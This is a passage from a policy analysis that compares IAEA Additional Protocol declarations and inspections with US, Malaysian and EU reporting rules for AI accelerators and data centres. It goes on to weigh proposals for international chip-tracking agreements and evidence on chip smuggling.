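The protocol comes closest to covering both stocks and flows with impure uranium and thorium. Every May, states declare their larger holdings of these materials and their larger shipments of them for non-nuclear purposes.

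## How the IAEA checks the declarations and where they fail

The IAEA can do a lot with a single entry in an export report. Ruritania's first report, for example, has an entry for the 34 tonnes of graphite that left on 1 June 2001 for Western Reactor Products in Exportania. Suppose that Exportania also has a protocol in force.

### From the export report to a visit

Analysts in Vienna first compare the shipment with what Exportania has declared about its own nuclear programme. A country that runs a graphite reactor, or has declared plans to build one, has an obvious use for 34 tonnes of graphite. If all its reactors use ordinary water, the IAEA will want to know what the graphite is for. *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) explains that such comparisons may uncover a state that is buying or making more than its declared programme needs.

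The IAEA can then ask Exportania for importer confirmation, which is due within 60 days. If it had asked on 1 September 2001, Exportania would have had until 31 October, 152 days after the graphite left. The wait can be longer. The export report for equipment that leaves on 1 July 2026 is due on 29 November, and even if the IAEA asks the importer that day, the answer is not due until 28 January 2027, almost seven months after the shipment.

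A confirmation covers only what the exporter reported, so Exportania could truthfully give one even if the company had since sold the graphite. To learn where the graphite is now, the IAEA has to request clarification, and it can ask either state. It might ask Ruritania for details of the order and Exportania for the graphite's present location. The protocol sets no deadline for these answers.

Confirmation also affects where inspectors can go. The IAEA's model protocol gives them access to locations that the importing state has identified in a confirmation, but does not mention locations that only the exporter has named. If the IAEA has not asked for confirmation, it needs some other ground for visiting such a location.

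| Place | When inspectors can ask to go | What they can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site | Selectively, without any open question | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared mines, impure uranium and thorium, exempted material, waste | Selectively, without any open question | The same except for seals, plus count and sample the material and examine records |
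| Annex I workshops, research laboratories, places identified in an importer confirmation | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other place the IAEA specifies | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Take environmental samples, and look around only if the results leave the question open |

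Without a confirmation, Western Reactor Products would probably fall in the last row, unless it was on a nuclear site or Exportania had declared it for some other reason. Swabs would help little there, because graphite that has never been near uranium leaves no nuclear traces. With a confirmation, inspectors could check whether the graphite was still there and, if not, read the shipping records.

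When the IAEA has a question, it normally has to let the state explain before requesting a visit to resolve it. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. The IAEA gives written notice of the visit, usually at least 24 hours ahead, with the reasons and the planned activities. A state that cannot provide access to a company must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The IAEA reports its activities to the state within 60 days, and the results within 30 days of establishing them.

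### Why the checking is selective

The protocol forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It does not state a reason, but its preamble partly explains the rule by calling for the frequency and intensity of the new measures to be kept to the minimum that their purpose allows. Governments had already refused in 1993 to have inspectors verify reports on equipment.

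There is also a practical argument for the rule. Many entries in a declaration like Ruritania's describe ordinary buildings, such as cafeterias. Visiting all of them every year would be expensive and would mostly confirm that their use had not changed. It would also repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq of focusing on declared sites, since a secret plant would not be on the list.

Random visits alone would be a weak test. If inspectors picked 5% of a state's declared locations at random each year, a particular false entry would have about a 60% chance of escaping a visit for ten years. They can do much better by choosing places where the information is inconsistent. For example, they might visit a workshop that reports making ten shielded flasks for used fuel but has bought enough lead for a hundred. The state cannot be sure which entries will attract attention. Even so, a visit that finds no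 problems is little evidence about places the IAEA has no reason to suspect.

### How trade analysis works

For each country, a "state evaluation group" of IAEA inspectors and analysts combines the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, open sources and reports from the IAEA's trade analysts.

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how Malin Ardhammar, a senior analyst, compares declarations with national trade statistics, the United Nations Comtrade database, industry websites and records of the IAEA's own technical assistance. She checks whether quantities, dates, addresses and the names of suppliers and recipients agree. Analysts regularly monitor trade in uranium and reactor parts, and look at goods such as lasers, carbon fibre and mass spectrometers case by case.

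Suppose a state reports that it exported to a foreign university a machine for chopping up used fuel. The importing state should have declared related research or a hot cell where operators could use the machine. If it declared neither, analysts can check the university's publications, satellite images for a new building, or customs records for other purchases. If another state has declared a factory that makes such machines but never reports exporting any, analysts can also ask who the factory's customers are.

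Trade statistics are a seriously limited check because customs offices classify goods by tariff codes that do not match the items in Annex II. Analysts use tables that link the two systems, but a code for graphite will also cover graphite for batteries and other industrial uses. An unusual figure is therefore a reason to ask questions but rarely proves anything.

The findings can change how closely the IAEA inspects a country even when nobody has broken a rule. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues explain in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (2021) that the IAEA uses trade analysis to help estimate how long a state would need to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It sorts the possible routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and checks the shorter routes more often and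 more intensively. A large import of enrichment equipment could shorten the estimate even for a state that had declared everything correctly.

The IAEA set up its trade analysis unit in November 2004, after Libya's secret weapons programme had exposed an international network of suppliers. In *Unfair Trade*, Tarvainen (2009), then head of the unit, describes a programme launched in 2006 to collect voluntary information from governments and companies. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had contacted some 20 states. Several were passing on details of refused export licences and of suspicious enquiries that companies had left unanswered. The idea is that a secret programme has to buy some of its equipment on the open market and leaves traces when it tries.

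The analysts gave the state evaluation groups about 90 reports in 2017, according to *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018). It is less clear what these reports have uncovered, and neither Tarvainen nor Mead gives an example of an export report exposing undeclared work. The nearest case is Libya, where Tarvainen writes that the IAEA had detected "weak indications" before the programme came to light in December 2003, but did not clearly understand whether they mattered. Confidentiality may explain the lack of published successes, but it also leaves outsiders with little evidence of how well the method works.

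### What the figures show

The annual safeguards report goes to governments, and the IAEA publishes only its conclusions and a summary. The restricted text of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) is available online, and has these figures for inspectors' work:

| Activity | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,102 | 2,195 |
| Checks of facility design | 601 | 633 |
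| Complementary access | 140 | 183 |
| Total | 2,843 | 3,011 |

In 2018, 135 states had protocols in force or were applying them provisionally, so these states averaged fewer than one and a half complementary access visits each. For 2025, Xinhua gives only a combined figure of nearly 3,000 field verifications, along with nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images. If complementary access was 5–6% of the total, as in 2017 and 2018, there were roughly 150 to 180 visits.

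There seems to be no public count of the declarations. If all 146 states with protocols sent every quarterly export report, the IAEA would receive 584 a year, most of them probably marked "Nothing to declare". The 2018 report has an appendix on reporting under the protocol, so the IAEA evidently keeps track. Some states fall behind with their safeguards reports. In *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, its statement on the report for 2025, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna urged the states concerned to correct "delay or omission of reporting".

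Reports can also arrive on time but be incomplete. Sevini and colleagues note that states sometimes omit parts and components of larger plants because they do not think these need declaring. The same can happen with items sent to a laboratory or pilot project rather than a full-sized facility.

The best public measure of the whole system is the "broader conclusion", the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The state must have both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, and the IAEA must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities and resolved any inconsistencies. For 2025 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EU. For 2018 the figures were 70 and 59. The share of these states with the conclusion was 54% in both years, although new protocols kept entering into force. States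 still under evaluation are not necessarily under suspicion. Ukraine is one of them because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of its material.

### South Korea's disclosures in 2004

South Korea's protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, so its initial declaration was due on 17 August. Within days of that date, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the state nuclear research institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Later disclosures revealed that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and that the institute had made about 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it.

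The amounts of enriched uranium and plutonium were far too small for a weapon, though some of the uranium was enriched to 77%. All of this work used nuclear material, so South Korea should have reported it at the time under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its declarations had omitted the enrichment for four years and the plutonium work for 22.

The protocol helped expose the laser work because it covers enrichment research even when no uranium is present. South Korea had earlier refused IAEA requests to visit the laser laboratories. Once the protocol was in force, South Korea had to declare the research there, and inspectors could ask for access and take swabs. The government said it had learned of the experiments while preparing the declaration. The IAEA already had its own lead on the plutonium, from environmental samples taken in the late 1990s.

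In November 2004 the IAEA's Board called the failures a matter of serious concern, but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The IAEA investigated further and first drew the broader conclusion for the country in 2008.

The South Korean case shows that a deadline can make a government question its own scientists, and that a state expecting IAEA visits has a reason to confess first. Both effects depend on the government wanting to settle the matter. No one can know whether the IAEA would have found the laser experiments if South Korea had kept quiet.

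### Iran since February 2021

Iran has never ratified its protocol. It applied the protocol voluntarily for about three years from 2003, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. Before the first period, inspectors had no right to prompt access beyond declared facilities. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes in *IAEA Safeguards* what happened when inspectors asked in February 2003 to see a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran first refused, then let them into part of the site, saying it had no keys to one building. They got full access in May but could not take samples until August, and by then Iran had altered the premises considerably.

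The IAEA told its Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three places that Iran had never declared. The inspectors used their access under the protocol to visit these places, starting in 2019.

When Iran stopped applying the protocol, the IAEA lost the annual information on centrifuge manufacturing, uranium mines and research without nuclear material. It can no longer count on Iran to confirm imports or to grant complementary access to places like Turquzabad. Other states must still report their exports to Iran, because the duty to report falls on the exporter. But those reports are little help in tracking centrifuges that Iran makes itself or goods that smugglers supply.

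Until June 2025, inspectors could still verify Iran's declared nuclear material under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. After the bombing that month, Iran let them into undamaged facilities but did not report on the damaged ones or give access to them, according to the IAEA head's statement to the Board (2026). In January 2026, the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without those reports and that access, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally impossible.

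The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after fighting resumed on 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's (2026) analysis of the agency's June report. In that report, quoted in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026), the IAEA said it could not provide any information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's estimate from before the June 2025 attacks includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, not far below weapons grade.

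An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 raised hopes that inspectors would return. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that IAEA head Rafael Grossi believed the agreement required inspections. Two days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said Iran had no plans to allow them. By September Iran was calling routine inspections "materially impracticable" (Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026)), and in November it still refused to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack.

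If inspectors return, Grossi wants them to start by checking whether the IAEA's seals are intact and whether any material is missing. That would begin to restore the IAEA's accounting of declared uranium, but it would not make up for the almost six years in which Iran has made no protocol declarations. The IAEA would still have to work out how many centrifuges Iran had built in that time and where they all were, probably from factory records and interviews that it has no clear right to demand.

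### What the reports leave out

Even when every state complies, the IAEA does not learn about all the equipment that matters. Besides the age of Annex II, there are five notable gaps.

In mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements, some of them exporters, had no Additional Protocol. These states need not report equipment exports, and without an exporter's report the IAEA cannot require the importer to confirm them. Hibbs, in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review*, explains why several of these states stayed out. Brazil objected that the nuclear-weapon states had not disarmed, Argentina would not move without Brazil, and Egypt was waiting for Israel to join the NPT. Help with drafting declarations will not remove these political objections. There is also little diplomatic momentum. According to *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the conference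 ended in May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row.

As a cheaper step, Goldschmidt wants the head of the IAEA to write to all member states, reminding them that the helpful information they should make available under the IAEA's Statute includes equipment exports. But states have been free to report these exports voluntarily since 1993, and few do.

Importing states do not routinely report transfers. Goldschmidt cites a 1998 contract in which Iran ordered laser enrichment equipment from a Russian supplier for an undeclared plant at Lashkar Ab'ad. IAEA experts judged that the complete system could have produced highly enriched uranium. He concludes that both the exporter and the importer should report every such transfer to the IAEA. The example gives only weak support for import reports, because a government hiding the plant would have been unlikely to report the delivery,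 and the IAEA would have had to rely mainly on the exporter's report. Import reports would be more useful for revealing transfers that careless or dishonest exporters had left out.

Nobody has to report deliveries within a country. In 2006 the IAEA's secretariat acknowledged that it had "no routine mechanism" for learning where sensitive equipment made domestically was, or what became of equipment removed from closed plants. Annex I declarations help a little because they show roughly how much a factory makes. A full register of equipment would take much more work, because an enrichment plant has thousands of centrifuges with many parts each, and its operator would have to record every replacement.

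Annex II has no dual-use items. Sevini and colleagues suggest that some be considered, along with equipment for making the weapon itself. They note that the negotiators deliberately worded the annex's title so that it would not exclude them. The main objection is the number of reports this would produce. Carbon fibre, for example, is used in centrifuge rotors but also in aircraft and bicycles, so most reports would concern innocent trade. For such goods, spot checks of trade data seem a better use of analysts' time than compulsory reports on every shipment, unless experts can specify the goods narrowly enough.

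Governments do not have to report the export licences they refuse. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another about refusals so that a buyer cannot simply try another country, but in 2009 the IAEA was not receiving this information regularly. The secretariat had unsuccessfully asked Committee 25 to recommend that all states supply it voluntarily, along with purchase enquiries and information from companies.

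A refused export can reveal more than a completed one, because it may show what a secret programme still lacks. Reporting it would also take little work, since the licensing office already has it on file. The main obstacle is confidentiality, because a refusal may rest on intelligence, and naming the buyer could damage a company that had done nothing wrong. The IAEA's outreach programme deals with this by agreeing on confidentiality with each participating state. The lack of reporting on refusals is probably the best gap to close first, and voluntary arrangements are likely to achieve more than a new legal duty that governments would resist.

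### Stricter rules for states that have broken theirs

Goldschmidt's main proposal is a temporary protocol for states that the IAEA has found in breach of their safeguards agreements. Other states would have no new duties, which answers much of the objection about burden.

| Subject | Additional Protocol | Goldschmidt's temporary protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of the initial declaration | By 15 May each year | Every quarter |
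| Imports of Annex II items | Confirmation within 60 days of a request | Every quarter, without a request |
| Past imports of Annex II equipment | Not declared | Declared back to the date the state joined the NPT |
| Annex II items made at home | Exports reported, domestic deliveries not | All reported |
| Sensitive equipment from closed plants | No separate report | Reported, with access to where the state keeps it |
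| Clarifications | No deadline | Within 24 hours |

If updates were quarterly and had the same 60-day deadline as export reports, the state would have to declare a new centrifuge workshop within about five months instead of 16. Inspectors could also interview people, copy original documents and look around undeclared sites without waiting months for environmental sample results.

Under Goldschmidt's plan, the UN Security Council would decide in advance to impose these rules whenever the IAEA asked. This is the weakest part of the plan, because each of the five permanent members would have to accept limits on its freedom to protect an ally. He concedes that the idea may seem "quixotic" while many states lack even the ordinary protocol.

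Wider reporting for all states faces different difficulties. Article 16 allows the Board to amend only the annexes. It could add dual-use items to Annex II, but new duties to report imports, domestic deliveries or refused licences would need changes to the protocol itself, and probably to national laws. Companies worry about revealing their customers and production, and Hibbs mentions a perception that firms in states without a protocol have a competitive advantage. The IAEA would also have to process more data without much more money. It still receives some declarations on paper, and in 2025 it described new software to enter their contents into its databases.

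Goldschmidt's system would give the IAEA more statements to compare with what suppliers report, and a missed 24-hour deadline would be a clear breach. But a dishonest government can file false reports every quarter as easily as every year, and he drew most of his examples from Iran, which is not carrying out the agreement it already has.

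## What must be reported today about AI chips and data centres

No international body receives declarations of AI accelerators, the chips built for training or running AI models. The reports that exist go to national governments, and most of the rules are American. These rules also apply outside the United States, because US export law covers accelerators that foreign factories make with US technology. A company that ships an accelerator from Taiwan to Malaysia, or sells it to another company inside Malaysia, may need a US licence or have to report to the US government.

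### From the chip factory to the data centre

A dozen or so companies design most of the world's accelerators, among them Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Outside China, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them. An accelerator then passes through several hands:

1. The chip factory, or "front-end fabricator", makes the circuits on silicon wafers.
2. A packaging company, or TSMC itself, joins the silicon to fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.
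3. A server maker such as Foxconn or Supermicro mounts the accelerators in servers, often eight to a machine.
4. The buyer installs the servers in a data centre, its own or someone else's, and may rent them out.

The early steps involve so few companies that a government could collect reports from all of them. Later the accelerators go to many buyers, sometimes through distributors, and a single one may cross several borders. If it goes from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico and then to a customer in Brazil, there are two international shipments to report.

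In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped about six million of its Blackwell processors in roughly a year, or some 1.5 million a quarter. He counted each package as two processors because it holds two large pieces of silicon, so a customs officer would have counted half as many. Any declaration would have to specify whether "one accelerator" means the package or the piece of silicon. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by converting all chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. It put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the total must be considerably higher now.

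### Half-yearly reports from approved data centres

The US programme for "validated end-users", buyers that the government has vetted in advance, is the part of the US rules closest to the Additional Protocol's pairing of exports and sites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. An approved data centre can receive accelerators without a separate licence for each shipment. It can be in any country to which exports would otherwise need a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. The agency expected only about ten applications.

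Companies that re-export accelerators (ship them from one foreign country to another) and the data centres report to the agency every six months. The companies list each approved buyer's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and export-control category of the goods. The data centres report their current inventory of what they have received, with the dates. The 2024 version also required the data centres to state who received the items, describe how they were using their computing power, and list their customers.

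Direct exporters from the United States do not file the shipment report, presumably because the government already has their customs filings. But every shipper, including direct exporters, must tell the data centre in writing what is in the shipment, a rule with no equivalent in the Additional Protocol.

Reports for January to June are due on 15 July, and reports for July to December on 15 January. An accelerator that arrives on 1 July 2026 has to appear in the inventory by 15 January 2027, 198 days later, while one that arrives on 31 December has to appear within 15 days. The average lag is about 106 days, almost the same as the 105 days for the IAEA's quarterly export report, because the American reporting period is twice as long but companies get 15 days to write the report, compared with 60 for governments. A company reporting on its own stock can evidently work faster than a government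 that first has to collect reports from others.

The agency can review the companies' records, including on site. The reports need not include serial numbers, so a data centre could meet the reporting duty by giving a correct total even if some of its machines were not the ones it had received.

### The January 2025 rule and its withdrawal

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced accelerators worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and controlled exports of the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training).

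The rule also split the data-centre programme in two. "Universal" users, with headquarters in the United States or a listed group of countries, could build almost anywhere. "National" users needed a separate authorisation for each country and faced a ceiling in each one. Both still had to report their inventories and dates of receipt every six months. Only national users had to list their customers, and neither group had to describe how it used the computing power.

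The ceilings were set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. According to the codified text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a national user could have 633 million TPP installed in one country in early 2025, equal to 40,000 H100s, and 5,064 million in 2027, equal to 320,000. The limit applied to installed chips, so those a company had lost, broken or resold did not count. It rose every quarter until the start of 2027, but companies reported their stock only twice a year, so a company could have exceeded its limit in February without having to report the figures until July.

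Universal users also had to notify the agency of a new location 180 days before any accelerators went there. This resembles the IAEA's old 180-day rule on design information for new plants.

Hardly any of this took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and a new rule formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the new rule removes most of the old one but keeps a few provisions, including the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. The universal and national authorisations were presumably among the provisions removed. The October 2024 programme predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so it probably survived, along with its half-yearly timetable.

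### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a presidential order now requires. Two parts of the rule matter for reporting.

The first concerns shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a higher than normal risk that accelerators will be diverted. Sending advanced accelerators to these countries now requires a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. In that case the shipper needs no licence but must file reports. For example, a supplier that files the reports can ship to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to ship to a Malaysian competitor.

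This duty covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so in this respect it is stricter than the Additional Protocol.

The second part concerns renting computing power. The US government had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy accelerators could therefore legally rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

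A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the accelerators are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That is only about 760 H100s, or fewer of a faster model. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the accelerators have arrived. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

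EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) mentions an exception for systems that only recommend products or posts. This exception, again, applies only if someone reports.

The rule on renting addresses who uses the chips, which neither a shipment report nor an inventory declaration would reveal. A data centre in Thailand could report every accelerator it received, still have all of them at the end of the year, and be renting the whole building to a company in Shanghai. Only a list of customers would show this, and since January 2025 the US government had been asking for less information about customers.

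### Reports from factories, and rules outside the United States

Some US reporting starts earlier, when chips are made. Chip factories and packaging companies often do not know what a customer will do with a chip, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for them. They must presume that certain advanced chips are AI accelerators for data centres, unless the designer is on an approved list or other good evidence shows otherwise. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 743*, a copy of the US regulations on special reports, has an entry for factories that make such chips for authorised designers. The Additional Protocol's nearest equivalent to these production reports is the annual declaration of Annex I manufacturing.

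The same regulations contain two older precedents, from before governments considered tracking computer exports because of AI. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, exporters of certain goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate exports of arms and dual-use technology, report every six months, though not on re-exports. eCFR's *High performance computers* includes a rule on post-shipment reports for powerful computers exported to a listed group of countries.

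Licences are another source of information. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of applications to sell accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 to China, if the seller meets certain conditions. But a licence shows only what a company is allowed to ship. China raised this objection to licence reports in Committee 24, and the objection applies equally to accelerators.

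Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. The permit system records only chips whose owners apply for a permit, so it misses smuggled ones. In November 2026, the trade ministry was checking whether accelerators imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully, according to EconoTimes. A regular inventory declaration from the company would have given the ministry a record to start from.

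To help save energy, a 2024 European Union regulation requires data centre operators whose computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts to report each year on such things as energy and water use, floor area and server capacity. The deadline is 15 May, the same as for the annual update to the IAEA, apparently by coincidence. The reports do not include a count of accelerators, but they could help check one. For example, an operator that declared 1,000 accelerators but used enough electricity for 10,000 would need to explain the difference.

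### A quarterly report that never became final

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports on AI development inside the United States. A company would have had to report if it was training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, had acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with fast enough connections between its machines, or planned to do either within six months. A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100s.

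The proposal rested on an executive order on AI by President Biden, and it had not been adopted when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It resembled the Additional Protocol's ten-year plans more than the Protocol's export reports, because companies would have reported what they intended to do. It would have covered almost none of the country's data centres. A company with ten separate clusters of 50,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of them unless it used them for a very large training run.

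### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would go beyond reporting and require a way to verify where exported accelerators are. By November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells a story from MIT Technology Review.

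*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The Commerce Department would choose among several options, including company attestations and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Such audits or inventories would amount to an inventory declaration that inspectors check.

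The most demanding option is a signal from the accelerator itself. A server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, an accelerator that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method works only while the accelerator is switched on and connected, so it cannot locate one in a warehouse or on a ship.

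The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology themselves, so both sides have an interest in whether tracking is considered feasible.

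Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits give a dishonest owner time to move things before the auditors come. She says inspections should be random or at very short notice. The IAEA's practice supports her, since its inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice of complementary access and it would be hard to fill or empty a hall of server racks in that time.

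The table sets out the main reporting rules and proposals as of late 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Who reports, and to whom | What | When | Shipments or inventories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data-centre programme, 2024 | Re-exporters, to the US government | Buyer, destination, quantity, value | 15 July and 15 January | Shipments |
| Same programme | Approved data centres, to the US government | Stock and dates of receipt | 15 July and 15 January | Inventories |
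| US rule of November 2026 | Suppliers of US-headquartered buyers in five countries, to the US government | Accelerators sent without a licence | As a condition of the exemption | Shipments |
| US rules for chip factories | Factories working for authorised designers, to the US government | Certain advanced chips | Under separate reporting rules | Neither (production) |
| Malaysian permits, 2025 | Exporters and shippers, to the Malaysian government | US AI chips leaving or passing through | Before shipment | Shipments |
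| EU data-centre reports, 2024 | Data-centre operators, to a European database | Energy, water, server capacity | 15 May each year | Inventories, but not of accelerators |
| US proposal of 2024, not adopted | AI developers and cluster owners, to the US government | Large training runs and clusters | Every quarter | Inventories, of very large clusters only |
| Chip Security Act, a bill | Depends on the mechanism chosen | Whether a chip has been diverted | Depends on the mechanism chosen | Possibly inventories |

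### Proposals for an international agreement

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states move all but the smallest clusters of accelerators into declared facilities, monitored by a new international agency. The agency would also monitor chip factories and follow new accelerators from there to the declared facilities. It would track both where accelerators are held and where they move, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material, instead of relying on occasional reports.

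*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers how states could check what others do with AI, including what the chips in a data centre are being used for. A count of the chips would not show this, but inspectors would need one to know whether they were looking at all of them.

The draft treaty's threshold is far lower than those in existing rules, as a conversion into H100s shows.

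| Threshold | As written | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
| EU data-centre reports | 500 kilowatts | 400, if the building held nothing else |
| US rule on renting, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 |
| US proposal of 2024 | 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 |

Sixteen H100s fit into two servers. A threshold that low would cover universities, hospitals and small companies, and a national authority would have the same trouble finding them as it has with small nuclear laboratories. Under the threshold of 100,000, an authority would have only a handful of companies to write to. The right number depends on what the states want to prevent, and the draft is meant to prevent much more than the US government is trying to.

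### How many accelerators go missing

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers bring into China. The best-known estimate for 2024 is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, resellers' offers and similar indirect evidence.

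A single smuggling case can be very large. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing the American broadcaster NBC, reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. If all of that money had been spent on eight-accelerator servers at about $300,000 each, it would have bought some 67,000 accelerators. These are charges, not convictions, and one prosecution is little evidence of how much is smuggled in total.

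The middle estimate of 140,000 accelerators smuggled in 2024 is a little under 1% of Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock at the end of 2025. A 1% error in an inventory of that stock could therefore hide a year of smuggling at that rate.

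## Declaring chip shipments separately from data-centre inventories

An inspector who counts the accelerators in a data centre also needs to know how many should be there. Shipment reports, which come from the sellers, can supply that number. If a group of governments agreed to declare both shipments and inventories to an international body, it would have to design a form for each. The nuclear rules are the closest precedent, but they are more useful for some design choices than for others.

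### The shipment report

A shipment could become reportable when a government licenses it, when the goods leave the seller or when they reach the buyer. Licences are the weakest choice, as they were for nuclear exports, because a licensed sale may never take place. They would also miss most domestic sales, which usually don't need a licence.

Confirming delivery matters more for accelerators than the Protocol's negotiators thought it did for nuclear equipment. Location checks that time a chip's reply cannot detect a diversion in transit (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The seller should therefore report the dispatch, and the buyer should confirm every delivery without waiting for a request. The nuclear experience gives little support for routine confirmation, which governments rejected in 1997, but many of those governments had no import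 records to draw on. A data centre that has just bought 1,000 accelerators will have a record of the purchase.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further, requiring 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, domestic or international, and the new agency's approval before it proceeds. The notice resembles the two weeks' warning that states give of large exports of nuclear material. Prior approval makes sense in a treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence, but governments that only want to know where accelerators are can use reports filed after the transfer, which do not delay ordinary sales.

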